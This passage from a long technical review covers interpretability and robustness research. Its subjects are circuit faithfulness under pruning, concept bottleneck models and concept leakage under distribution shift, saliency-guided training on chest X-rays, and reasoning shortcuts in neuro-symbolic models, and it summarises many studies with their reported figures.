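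A third commenter asked whether this was just the lottery ticket hypothesis. Anyone who searches through enough random pieces of metal will find a usable screw, but a screw's shape can still tell us something about its purpose. Drori replied that researchers train a winning ticket after selecting it, whereas the random networks cited in the post were never trained, and the commenter accepted the correction.

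Drori states that the results show a flaw in the pruning method and provide little evidence about whether sparse training is promising. The pronoun experiment supports this distinction, since the sparse model itself usually chose the right pronoun on same-gender prompts. Drori also mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits than dense ones, but that comparison depends on the same pruning method. Drori therefore suggests repeating it with a method that also requires circuits to be faithful.

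Extracted circuits can still help researchers correctly predict how the full model will behave on new data. Besides predicting failures on long lists, Gao and colleagues used their bracket-counting circuit to correctly predict that an unmatched opening bracket in an earlier code comment would make the full model close a flat list with two brackets. They acknowledge that replacing units with averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness, but this prediction is convincing because they tested it on the unpruned model. Interpreting each circuit by hand took about a day of a researcher's time, which went into removing unnecessary units and checking what the others did.

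### Circuits in larger language models

The same problem appears in ordinary dense models with billions of weights. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, extracted circuits from GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They measured the faithfulness of a circuit C as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)),

where m is the model's preference for the right answer over a chosen wrong one, G is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every part of the circuit disabled. A circuit that matches the full model scores 1.

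The researchers wrote several versions of each task and tested whether a circuit found on one version worked on another. In one task, the prompt lists objects in boxes and asks what a particular box contains. For Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Of 136 pairs of task versions, 43 had circuits that transferred in both directions, 86 in only one direction, and seven in neither. The full models could do these tasks, so a failed transfer usually means the circuit left out something the model uses.

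Circuits can also do better than the model they are supposed to explain. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) studied a circuit in GPT-2 Small that identifies the recipient in a sentence with two names. The circuit outperformed the full model on prompts changed to repeat the recipient's name. The original circuit had cut off paths from the added name, and restoring some of them brought its behaviour closer to the model's.

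Even on a single set of prompts, there may be no unique circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls it strong circuit non-uniqueness when two circuits with little overlap both keep a model's accuracy on a task within a small tolerance. Such circuits may still give different answers on other prompts, a risk that Drori's pronoun rules illustrate.

Drori also called for similar tests of attribution graphs, which trace how a model produced one answer. Some of these graphs use cross-layer transcoders, which replace parts of the network with features that are easier to read. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested these transcoders on a toy model whose true computation was known. The transcoders could turn a multi-step calculation into a sum of one-step calculations that gave the same outputs.

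Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, propose a partial remedy. They repeatedly delete a random share of the examples and extract a circuit from the rest, then keep only the parts that appear almost every time. For image networks, their main settings guarantee that those parts stay in the circuit if any one example is added, removed or replaced. In one illustration, the method kept units that respond to a crocodile's teeth and dropped one that responds to birds.

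The certified circuits also scored much higher under distribution shift. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, the full network scored 7%, ordinary circuits 60% and certified circuits 94%. But Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit would score 100% if it labeled every picture "crocodile". A circuit that scores 94% where the network scores 7% also can't reliably predict the network's outputs.

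Stability also doesn't guarantee that a circuit follows the right rule. If every pruning prompt contains names of opposite genders, every random subset of those prompts will too, so pruning on each subset could produce a circuit that uses the second name.

### Predicting the rule from inside the model

People might still be able to predict how a model will generalize by looking inside it, without building a simplified version. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested this on 270 small transformers trained to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Every valid string in training was properly nested, and every invalid one had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could classify them all correctly by checking the nesting or just comparing the counts. The OOD test used strings such as "())(", which has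 equal counts but isn't properly nested.

All 270 models were at least 99% accurate in distribution, but they generalized differently. On the OOD strings, 66 models followed the counting rule without exception, and 28 gave the nesting rule's answer at least 90% of the time. Another 18 judged the OOD strings by their first symbol alone, a rule that would have failed on the training data. All 18 had one layer and no weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights. The researchers suggest that this rule was left over from early training, and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

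Using only in-distribution strings, the researchers then looked for attention heads that mark the places where more brackets have closed than opened. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the OOD strings, but the method missed about a third of the models that did so. A model's depth, width and weight decay predicted which rule it followed better than the heads did, but only when the researchers had already seen other models with the same settings. For new combinations of depth and weight decay, predictions from the settings were close to chance, while the heads were still useful.

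However, the heads that predicted the nesting rule did not always help models follow it. Li and colleagues disabled the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. This made models follow the rule less often if their heads had consistently focused on the nesting errors in the OOD strings, but more often if their heads had focused on the other positions, even though those heads also predicted the rule.

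In a second experiment, 79 language models learned to turn English statements into questions. An attention head that found the main verb's auxiliary in sentences like those used in training again predicted which models would follow the grammatical rule on new ones, but disabling that head made almost no difference. Both experiments used simple tasks with two candidate rules that the researchers knew in advance. With a large language model, nobody has a complete list of the rules it might have learned, or hundreds of similar models to compare it with.

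The bracket experiment also suggests why pruning on familiar data is risky. Disabling the attention patterns lowered in-distribution accuracy by only 0.6% on average, but had large effects on the OOD strings. Across models, the two effects were weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that models have backup mechanisms that compensate for the loss on familiar inputs but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. Pruning based only on familiar inputs could therefore remove a part that has little effect on those inputs, even if the model's behaviour after a shift depends on it.

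## Do models that predict through named concepts resist spurious cues?

A circuit extracted after training may leave out something the full model relies on. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) avoids this problem in its last step, which receives only the scores for the named concepts. If a CBM classifies bird species using only concepts that describe the bird, the background can affect the prediction only by changing those scores. The model should therefore resist background cues as long as it still detects the concepts correctly on new backgrounds.

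### From image to concepts to label

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the model in two steps:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ).

The concept detector g turns an input x, such as a photograph, into k concept scores ĉ. The label predictor f turns those scores into a predicted label ŷ. Each training example comes with its true concepts c as well as its true label y. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

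- Independent training fits g to the true concepts, and separately fits f to predict labels from the true concepts. The label predictor first receives predicted concepts when the model is in use.
- Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to the scores that g produces, so f can adapt to g's mistakes.
- Joint training fits both parts at once by minimizing the label loss plus λ times the concept loss.

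As λ approaches zero, joint training becomes ordinary training, and nothing makes the scores match the concepts they are named after. As λ grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training.

The researchers tested these models on knee X-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs, and on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. On the X-rays, the bottlenecks were slightly more accurate than an opaque network. On the birds, the opaque network misclassified 17.5% of new photographs, the joint bottleneck 19.9%, and the other two bottlenecks about 24%.

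When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten predicted X-ray concepts with their true values, the root-mean-square error fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a severity scale from 0 to 3. But when λ was too low, replacing the concepts made the predictions slightly worse, because the concept scores didn't match their names well.

### The same birds on new backgrounds

To test the bottlenecks under distribution shift, Koh and colleagues built TravelingBirds by pasting the birds onto photographs of places. In the training set, each species appeared in its own kind of place, with every black-billed cuckoo on a forest path, for example. In the test set, they shuffled the pairings, so the cuckoos were in coffee shops.

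The opaque network misclassified 62.7% of the test photographs of birds. The independent and joint bottlenecks each misclassified 48.2%, and the sequential one misclassified 49.6%.

Koh and colleagues say the difference arises because many species share each concept. Black-winged birds, for example, appear against many kinds of background in the training photographs, which weakens the link between the concept and any one background.

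A rule based on background can also take longer to describe for a concept than for a species. A network can recognize a species by learning one kind of place, but to recognize black wings that way it might have to learn 40, so looking at the wing would be simpler. The background still predicts every concept perfectly in training, because the researchers gave all birds of a species the same concept labels. A concept that belongs to only one species would therefore offer no protection.

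The concept detectors may still have relied partly on the backgrounds, since they got about 7% of the concepts wrong on TravelingBirds, or roughly eight per photograph, compared with about 3% on ordinary bird photographs. Koh and colleagues warn that the benefit depends on the concepts and the distribution shift, and they don't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

*Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models* (Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou, 2023) reports a similar test with coloured backgrounds. Each species appeared against its assigned colour 80% of the time in training and 30% of the time in the shifted test. The paper also introduces coop-CBM, which has an extra output during training that predicts the species directly from the features used to detect concepts. The final prediction still depends only on the concept scores. One version adds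 a penalty that separates the features of images with different concepts.

| Model | In-distribution accuracy | Accuracy after the shift | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque network | 86.9% | 27.7% | 59.2 |
| Independent bottleneck | 81.1% | 30.9% | 50.2 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 81.2% | 30.8% | 50.4 |
| Joint bottleneck | 83.6% | 32.9% | 50.7 |
| Concept embedding model | 84.0% | 34.0% | 50.0 |
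| coop-CBM | 84.9% | 35.4% | 49.5 |
| coop-CBM with the penalty | 85.8% | 36.2% | 49.6 |

Every concept model was less accurate than the opaque network in distribution but more accurate after the shift. Their relative robustness is therefore positive, and their effective robustness should be too, since their lower in-distribution accuracy would predict lower accuracy after the shift. The concept models still lost about 50 points of accuracy under the shift, and their smallest gains over the opaque network are uncertain because the margins of error are two to three points.

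The results were less consistent in other tests. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou also trained models to classify faces as male or female, with blonde hair as the spurious cue. After the shift, the independent and sequential bottlenecks scored about the same as the opaque network (76%), while the joint bottleneck scored 80.1% and the better version of coop-CBM scored 82.0%. That version also beat the opaque network by an average of 1.6 points on distorted bird photographs, but it was already 1.8 points ahead on clean ones, which explains the gain.

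### Concepts from medical textbooks

*A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (Yang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) presents KnoBo, a method in which a language model retrieves passages from medical textbooks or PubMed, a database of medical papers, and uses them to choose clinically relevant concepts. KnoBo then automatically trains a detector for each concept.

The researchers tested KnoBo on 20 datasets of chest X-rays and skin lesions. The shifts between training and test data included changes of hospital and confounding, where the patient's sex or race predicted the diagnosis in training but not in testing. On the confounded datasets, KnoBo outperformed fine-tuned image networks by 32.4% on average. Concepts drawn from PubMed worked better than those from the other sources.

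This large gain is plausible, because medical texts mostly describe signs of disease and seldom the quirks of one hospital's scanner. But KnoBo also had information the fine-tuned networks lacked. Teney and colleagues argued that the training data alone can't show which of two equally predictive features is the right one, and a textbook can help identify it. The comparison doesn't show how much an opaque network would gain from the same knowledge.

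Concepts that a model learns without human guidance can themselves be spurious. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes a model that learned its own concepts from dashboard-camera images. Background features dominated these concepts, and more important features, such as red lights, were missing. A weak form of supervision reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

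### Three parts that can fail

Many recent bottlenecks use a foundation model, a large pretrained network such as CLIP, to process the image. The developers leave this network unchanged and give each concept a direction in its feature space. If φ(x) stands for the network's features, the model computes

concept scores = Cφ(x), label scores = WCφ(x) + b.

Each row of C is the direction for one concept, and W and b make up the label predictor. Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, list three ways such a model can fail:

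- The concept detector fails if noise or blur changes the scores, even though the picture still shows the same concepts.
- The label predictor fails if the concepts in the picture really do change, for example from water to land, and the predictor relied on them.
- The concept set fails if it lacks something the task requires, so that no label predictor could work both before and after the shift.

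Choi and colleagues compared three bottlenecks with two opaque classifiers that used the same CLIP features. One was a linear probe, a linear classifier trained directly on the features. The other was zero-shot classification, which matches each picture to the class names without any training on the task. The table shows average accuracy over the classes in Waterbirds and in Metashift, another dataset in which high-level content such as the background changes.

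| Classifier | Waterbirds, before | Waterbirds, after | Metashift, before | Metashift, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 82.6% | 61.1% | 95.7% | 94.7% |
| Linear probe | 97.4% | 54.1% | 97.3% | 80.4% |
| Bottleneck, general-purpose concepts | 97.8% | 32.0% | 97.9% | 84.5% |
| Bottleneck, concepts learned from the data | 98.8% | 45.0% | 97.2% | 90.5% |
| Bottleneck, concepts proposed by GPT-3 | 98.8% | 46.2% | 98.0% | 83.7% |

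All three bottlenecks beat the linear probe after the shift on Metashift, but on Waterbirds they scored below both the probe and the 50% expected from guessing, so they probably relied on the background in most pictures. Choi and colleagues mention "grass" and "beach" as examples of concepts. A bottleneck with concepts like these gives the label predictor the spurious cue as a direct input.

They also propose CONDA, which adjusts all three parts of the bottleneck using unlabelled images from after the shift. It raised the bottlenecks' accuracy to 61–63% on Waterbirds and about 94% on Metashift. But CONDA gets its provisional labels from the zero-shot classifier or the linear probe, whichever is more confident. Zero-shot classification alone was about as accurate as the adjusted bottlenecks, so much of the improvement may come from an opaque model.

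In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) tried to fix the label predictor by arranging the concepts in a causal graph. An algorithm looks for statistical links between concepts, and a language model that can consult background texts removes those that are not causal. The concept bottleneck model then predicts each concept from its causes.

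In one test, models had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. All the odd digits were green in training, and all the even ones were green in the test. The language model correctly removed the link between colour and oddness, but the causal model still failed, as did all the others. The network that scored the concepts from the image had learned to rely on colour, so its scores were wrong before they reached the causal graph.

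The graph helped only after the researchers supplied the correct digit by hand. The causal model's accuracy then rose to about 90%, while the other models improved less because they still linked colour to oddness. This is a modest success, since anyone who can supply the digit already knows whether it is odd. The experiment mainly shows that a sound label predictor cannot make up for a concept detector that uses the spurious cue.

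Concept detectors can also fail when there is no spurious cue. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) tested three CLIP-based bottlenecks on ten kinds of image distortion, such as noise, fog and missing pixels. The worst distortions lowered accuracy by up to 66 percentage points on ImageNet and 73 on bird photographs. At the highest severity, the top-scoring concept changed in 82–91% of ImageNet pictures and 89–100% of bird pictures, averaged over the distortions. Some of these changes may be harmless, since a list of thousands of concepts probably contains near-synonyms. But someone who used the top concept to explain a prediction would usually get a different explanation for the distorted picture.

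The table compares the three bottlenecks to a linear probe at medium severity. LF-CBM and PCBM define their concepts by name, while DCBM forms its concepts from groups of similar image fragments.

| Classifier | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, distorted | Birds, clean | Birds, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 79.7% | 56.7% | 81.4% | 59.1% |
| LF-CBM | 75.5% | 53.2% | 75.1% | 39.7% |
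| PCBM | 72.0% | 49.7% | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| DCBM | 69.8% | 45.1% | 75.8% | 35.1% |

The linear probe was more accurate than every bottleneck on both clean and distorted pictures. On ImageNet, the distortions lowered the probe's accuracy by 23 points and that of LF-CBM and PCBM by 22 points each. The drops may be similar because these two bottlenecks computed 4,589 concept scores from only 512 CLIP features. If the concept directions cover the whole feature space, the label predictor can reproduce any linear classifier on those features. On birds, LF-CBM had 329 concepts and PCBM had 112, too few to reproduce every such classifier. Their accuracy fell by 35 and 27 points, compared with 22 for the probe.

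Zhang and colleagues then removed the concepts whose scores changed most under distortion and retrained the label predictors. This raised accuracy on distorted images by 0.7 to 1.3 points on ImageNet and by 1.8 to 9.5 points on birds. Random subsets of the same size never helped, so the gain came from the choice of concepts. The bottlenecks still did worse than the linear probe, and choosing the concepts required distorted copies of the training images.

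### The bottleneck or the extra labels?

In the TravelingBirds experiment, the bottleneck models learned from concept labels that the opaque network never received. All birds of a species had the same labels, so this extra information would fit in a table with a row for each of the 200 species and a column for each of the 112 concepts. The table shows which species share features, regardless of the background.

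An opaque network can also use the concept labels if it learns to predict the concepts as an additional task. Koh and colleagues trained such a network on the ordinary bird photographs, and it had the lowest error of all their models, 16.2%. But they left it out of the TravelingBirds test because users can't intervene on its concepts, so their results can't separate the effect of the bottleneck from the effect of the labels.

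The coloured-background results give some indirect evidence that restricting what the label predictor receives does not in itself protect a model from spurious cues. The models in that test differed in how strict this restriction was. Independent training is strict, because the label loss never influences the concept scores. Joint training is looser, and a concept embedding model is looser still, because it passes on a list of numbers for each concept instead of a single score, which leaves more room for leakage. If the restriction itself protected a model, the strict bottlenecks should have lost the least accuracy, but all the concept models lost between 49 and 51 points. In the face test, the strict bottlenecks did no better than the opaque network, while the looser models in the table gained four to six points.

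This suggests that the concept labels matter more than the strictness of the bottleneck. But every model that received the labels also had some kind of bottleneck, so a direct test would need an opaque network trained on the same labels.

A theoretical result by Koh and colleagues also points to the quality of the labels. They consider a linear problem with d inputs and k concepts, where σ_Y² is the amount of noise in the labels and σ_C² the amount in the concepts. With enough data from the training distribution,

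(excess error of an independent bottleneck) / (excess error of ordinary regression) ≤ ((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

With 1,000 inputs, ten concepts and concept labels a tenth as noisy as the target labels, the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the excess error. If the two kinds of label are equally noisy, the bound is about half, and it approaches 1 as the concept labels get noisier. The result doesn't cover distribution shift, but it shows that a bottleneck's advantage can depend on how much reliable information the concept labels add.

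The CLIP-based bottlenecks fit this pattern. Most got their concepts from language models or image data rather than from human labels for each picture, and they had no consistent advantage over a linear probe. But CLIP's pretraining may also have made the linear probe a stronger baseline than the opaque networks in the other experiments.

People can also supply extra information while leaving the model opaque, by marking the relevant part of each training image. In *Explainable Deep Classification Models for Domain Generalization*, Zunino, Bargal and colleagues (2020) trained a network on photographs in which people had outlined the objects. On every fifth pass through the data, they computed a saliency map for each image, which shows how much each area contributed to the network's answer. If the peak of the map was outside the object, they blocked the network's activations there for that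 update.

The researchers then tested the network on six kinds of image it had never seen, including paintings, sketches and clip art. Its average accuracy was about 51%, roughly 1.3 percentage points higher than an ordinary network's (a relative gain of 2.56%). Accuracy on new photographs was almost the same for both networks (62.0% and 61.9%), so better in-distribution performance doesn't explain the gain. But applying the method on every tenth pass instead of every fifth lowered the average by 0.7 points, so about half of the gain depends on that setting.

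Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, combined a similar idea with adversarial training, which exposes a network to images altered to cause mistakes. They also penalized saliency maps that differed from a guide map. They trained on one collection of photographs at a time and tested on three others. Across the 12 pairings of training and test collections, accuracy averaged 65.9%, compared with 61.5% for ordinary training.

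The default guide map was a greyscale copy of the photograph, which shows the background as well as the object. It therefore gives little information about which parts of the picture are relevant, and other parts of the method may account for most of the gain. But when Chen and colleagues used guide maps made by people and kept the rest of the method the same, average accuracy on three unseen collections rose from 41.3% to 47.5%. This is fairly direct evidence that human labels help even without a bottleneck. Keeping the greyscale guide but computing saliency maps in a less noisy way also raised the average, to 45.1%.

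### Does it help to correct where a model looks?

If these methods work by directing a network to the right part of the image, networks with better saliency maps should generalize better. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested this on chest X-rays in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. In one task, 90% of the training patients with an enlarged heart came from one of two imaging centres. In the other, 90% of the training patients with pneumonia were X-rayed from the same side, either front or back. The test data reversed both patterns.

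For the heart task, the researchers marked a circle that left out the edges of the image. For pneumonia, they used boxes that experts had drawn around the signs of disease. They compared ordinary training with five ways of using the marked region, including ActDiff, a method they introduced. ActDiff shuffles the pixels outside the region to make a masked image, and minimizes

classification loss + λ‖o(x_masked) − o(x)‖,

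where o(x) stands for the network's internal features. This encourages the network to compute the same features whatever is outside the region.

The table shows AUC on the shifted test data, where 0.5 is chance. Overlap is the area shared by the saliency map and the marked region, divided by the total area they cover together.

| Method | How it uses the marked region | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
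|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Does not use it | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Masked images | Trains only on masked images | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | Makes the features of full and masked images similar | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | Trains features that a second network can't identify as coming from full or masked images | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
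| GradMask | Penalizes the effect of outside pixels on the gap between the class scores | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | Penalizes the effect of outside pixels on the log-probabilities | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

On the pneumonia task, ActDiff raised AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 even though its saliency maps overlapped less with the marked regions. GradMask improved the overlap, but its predictions were no better than chance. On the heart task, ActDiff and GradMask improved both measures, but training on masked images gave the highest AUC and improved overlap only slightly. Across all the X-ray runs, Viviano and colleagues found no positive correlation between overlap and AUC. They did find one on artificial images, where the spurious cue was a box in a corner, well away from the shapes that determined the label.

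The methods could also perform worse than ordinary training when there was no shift. When the researchers removed the link between disease and imaging centre or view, ordinary training reached an AUC of 0.93 on hearts and 0.76 on pneumonia, while ActDiff reached 0.63 and 0.60. The gains under shift may also be overstated, because the researchers tuned every method on validation data with the same reversed pattern as the test data. A developer usually wouldn't have such data.

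Viviano and colleagues suggest that a network can learn features inside the marked region that also respond to similar patterns outside it. The spurious cue can also be inside the region. Lungs look different in an X-ray taken from the other side, so a network can use only the lung area and still predict the disease from the view. A map showing that a model uses the lungs is therefore weak evidence that it has learned to recognize pneumonia.

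## Can a model satisfy the constraint while its concepts mean something else?

A concept score can mislead people much as a saliency map can. A score labeled "webbed feet" may contain information besides the concept, or track something else entirely. Either way, the model satisfies the interpretability constraint, and it may be just as accurate on familiar data.

### The difference between 0.91 and 0.93

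Suppose a CBM has to tell mallards from Canada geese using a single concept, "webbed feet". Both species have webbed feet, so the concept can't distinguish them. But in the training photographs all the mallards are on water and all the geese are on grass, and the concept detector outputs 0.93 over water and 0.91 over grass. A person would read either score as "webbed feet, almost certainly". A label predictor can compute 500 × (score − 0.92), which is +5 for mallards and −5 for geese. With a sigmoid, it then assigns 99.3% probability to the correct species in every training photograph.

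This is leakage, because the score carries information about the label that is not part of the named concept. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define its amount as

H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where y is the label, c the true concepts, ĉ the concept scores, and H the uncertainty that remains about the label. If the two species are equally common, the true concept leaves one bit of uncertainty and the score removes all of it, so the leakage is one bit. If the background matched the species in only 95% of the photographs, the leakage would be about 0.71 bits. Once the backgrounds become random, the score still reveals the background, but the model is right only half the time.

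To estimate leakage, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the model's concept scores, then compare their losses. They tested this mainly on synthetic data in which they controlled the leakage. The estimates generally rose and fell with the true amount, but they depended on the type of classifier, and a few were negative, although an amount of information can't be. The measure also can't show whether leakage will hurt after a shift, because it doesn't distinguish a "webbed feet" score that leaks the shape of the beak from one that leaks the background, which is more likely to change.

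### A bottleneck that lets everything through

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that leakage results from training, which rewards each internal component zⱼ for predicting its concept cⱼ but doesn't penalize it for containing other information. In the extreme case, a component could encode the whole image and still predict its concept perfectly.

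Their remedy, the minimal CBM, adds a penalty for whatever the concept doesn't explain. Training maximizes

log q(y | z) + β Σⱼ log q(cⱼ | zⱼ) − γ Σⱼ D(p(zⱼ | x) ‖ q(zⱼ | cⱼ)).

The first two terms reward correct labels and concepts. In the third, D measures how far the component's distribution for the image x is from one that depends on the true concept alone. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls zⱼ towards 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, whatever else is in the image. Training also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to zⱼ. If a sigmoid function turns zⱼ into the score, scores of 0.91 and 0.93 correspond to zⱼ values of 2.31 and 2.59, so the noise would hide most of the difference.

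The table compares models on bird photographs and on Shapes3D, a set of artificial images of objects in coloured rooms. The unnamed features are floor and wall colour in Shapes3D, and attributes left out of the concept set for the birds. "Extra information" is the share of uncertainty about these features that the model's components remove beyond what the true concepts do.

| Model | Shapes3D, extra information | Shapes3D, accuracy | Birds, extra information | Birds, accuracy |
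|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque network | 45.5% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Ordinary CBM | 18.1% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Minimal CBM, weak penalty | 2.5% | 100.0% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Minimal CBM, strong penalty | 0.0% | 30.1% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

The Shapes3D task was to name the object's shape, which was not among the concepts. The ordinary CBM scored 100%, while two earlier variants that restrict what passes from the concept predictions to the label scored about 30%, so most of the ordinary CBM's accuracy must come from leakage. The minimal CBM with a weak penalty also scored 100%, so it must still have leaked the shape, although it had discarded most of the information about the room's colours. On the bird data, the ordinary CBM retained as much extra information as the opaque network.

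The penalty would not stop every shortcut. If every web-footed bird in the training set is on water and no other bird is, a component that detects water matches the concept "web-footed" exactly on that data. It carries no extra information for the penalty to remove, but it will be wrong when the backgrounds change.

### Covering the bird's tail

One way to find such a component is to change parts of the image that shouldn't matter. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) blacked out either the part of a bird that a concept describes or a part that belongs to an unrelated concept. In a standard CBM, the concept's score changed by an average of 0.113 when the relevant part was covered and 0.107 when the unrelated part was covered. Covering one bird's tail didn't change the prediction of its tail colour, because the model inferred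 the colour from the body or head. On photographs of everyday scenes, the model distinguished relevant from irrelevant parts somewhat better, with changes of 0.144 for relevant parts and 0.095 for irrelevant ones.

A newer design, ProbCBM, represents each concept with a probability distribution. Its scores changed by only 0.008 and 0.007 when parts of the birds were covered, less than those of the earlier models. But a tail-colour score that hardly changes when the tail is covered can't depend much on the tail. Any of these models would probably fail on a new species with an unfamiliar combination of tail and body colours.

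Raman and colleagues also tested artificial images of triangles and squares in which the shape in one position gave no information about the others. Networks with three to seven layers identified every shape correctly. But altering only pixels outside the relevant region could change a concept score by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 with seven layers. This is a worst case, since the changes could be of any size and produce images unlike any in training. Still, a concept detector can respond even to regions that contain no information about the concept.

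Stopping training early, penalizing large weights and training on adversarial images all failed to solve the problem without lowering accuracy. Training on more varied combinations of concepts reduced one measure, the largest difference in score between real images with the same concept value. When the training set included half of the available combinations, that difference fell to 0.06 on the artificial images and 0.14 on photographs.

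### When corrections don't help

People can correct a CBM's concept scores while using it, which should help most on unfamiliar images, but leakage can undermine these corrections. Suppose a user confirms that a goose has webbed feet, and the software sets the score to a standard high value such as 0.95. The label predictor from the earlier example then computes 500 × (0.95 − 0.92) = 15 and classifies the goose as a mallard. If the user confirms the concept for every bird, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, even though every correction is true. Almudévar and colleagues found a milder effect even without a distribution shift, with corrections to several concepts sometimes raising an ordinary CBM's error.

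Concept embedding models (CEMs) compute two vectors from the image for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent". Correcting a concept selects the right vector, but that vector still contains other information about the image. The extra information helps on familiar images when the named concepts are not enough to determine the label. On shifted images, however, the vectors can contain values that the label predictor never saw in training.

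In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found that even mild random noise in the images caused this. After users had corrected every concept, a CEM was still much less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones. An ordinary CBM was equally accurate on both, because the corrections had replaced everything that came from the image. The researchers call the CEM's problem leakage poisoning.

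Their alternative, MixCEM, starts from two fixed lists for each concept and adds information from the image only when the model is confident:

cᵢ = c̄ᵢ + (1 − H(p̂ᵢ)) · rᵢ(x).

Here c̄ᵢ is the fixed list for "present" or "absent", rᵢ(x) is the adjustment computed from the image x, and H(p̂ᵢ) is the uncertainty of the predicted concept in bits. The adjustment has a weight of 0.92 if the model gives a concept a 99% probability, and 0.03 if it gives 60%. Training also rewards the model for predicting the label from the fixed lists alone, and it randomly drops adjustments so that the label predictor learns to work without them.

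On clean images, MixCEM's accuracy was within about two points of the best concept model on most tasks. Its main gains came from corrections on noisy images. In a test with 50 kinds of animals and only a tenth of the usual concepts, MixCEM outperformed a CEM by up to about 48%. Without corrections, the gains were smaller. On bird photographs with 5% noise and a quarter of the concepts, MixCEM scored 29.7% and the CEM 24.1%, while both scored over 74% on clean photographs.

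The corrections give a model true information about the test image, so an improvement doesn't show that the model generalizes well by itself. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore compared the models with a classifier that received only the corrected concepts. A model that does worse than this classifier would do better if it ignored the image. Among the models designed for incomplete concept sets, only MixCEM usually matched or beat the classifier, though it did worse on one dataset of small photographs.

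MixCEM also did better on TravelingBirds, where each species' usual background changes after training. When the set of concepts was incomplete and every concept in it was corrected, MixCEM beat an improved version of the CEM by more than ten points. But with a complete set and no corrections, ProbCBM was more accurate. MixCEM's protection depends on the model becoming uncertain, so it can fail when a spurious cue leaves the model confident and wrong. The method also can't help users correct a concept they can't see in the image.

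### Right rules, wrong concepts

In a CBM, the label predictor learns how to use the concepts, which can introduce errors. Neuro-symbolic models can avoid this source of error by having a neural network predict the concepts and then applying human-written rules to determine the label. Because concept labels are expensive, developers usually train these models on the final labels alone and rely on the rules to force the network to learn the right concepts.

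*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a concept predictor that, given the rules, achieves the highest possible likelihood on the training labels with concepts that don't match the true ones. Better optimization can't remove the shortcut because it is already optimal, and more examples of the same kind can't remove it either.

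Their main example is a self-driving car with the rule "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian". If its network labels both as "red light" and never uses "pedestrian", the car still makes the right decision in every scene. But suppose a developer reuses the network in an ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. In an emergency, the ambulance could then fail to stop for a pedestrian because the network labels the pedestrian as a red light.

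| Scene | Concepts the network predicts | Car's decision | Ambulance's decision | Right decision for the ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | none | go | go | go |
| Red light | red light | stop | go | go |
| Pedestrian | red light | stop | go | stop |
| Red light and pedestrian | red light | stop | go | stop |

The ambulance drives on in both scenes that contain a pedestrian. The images are the same as before, and both rules are correct. But the new rule, unlike the old one, depends on a distinction that the network didn't have to learn to fit the old labels.

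### Counting the possible meanings

A developer can count reasoning shortcuts before training anything. Let g stand for the true concepts in a scene, α(g) for the concepts that the network assigns to it, and β for the rule. Assuming that the true concepts determine the label and that people could in principle read them off the image, the number of shortcuts with one fixed assignment per scene is

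Σ_α 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data] − 1.

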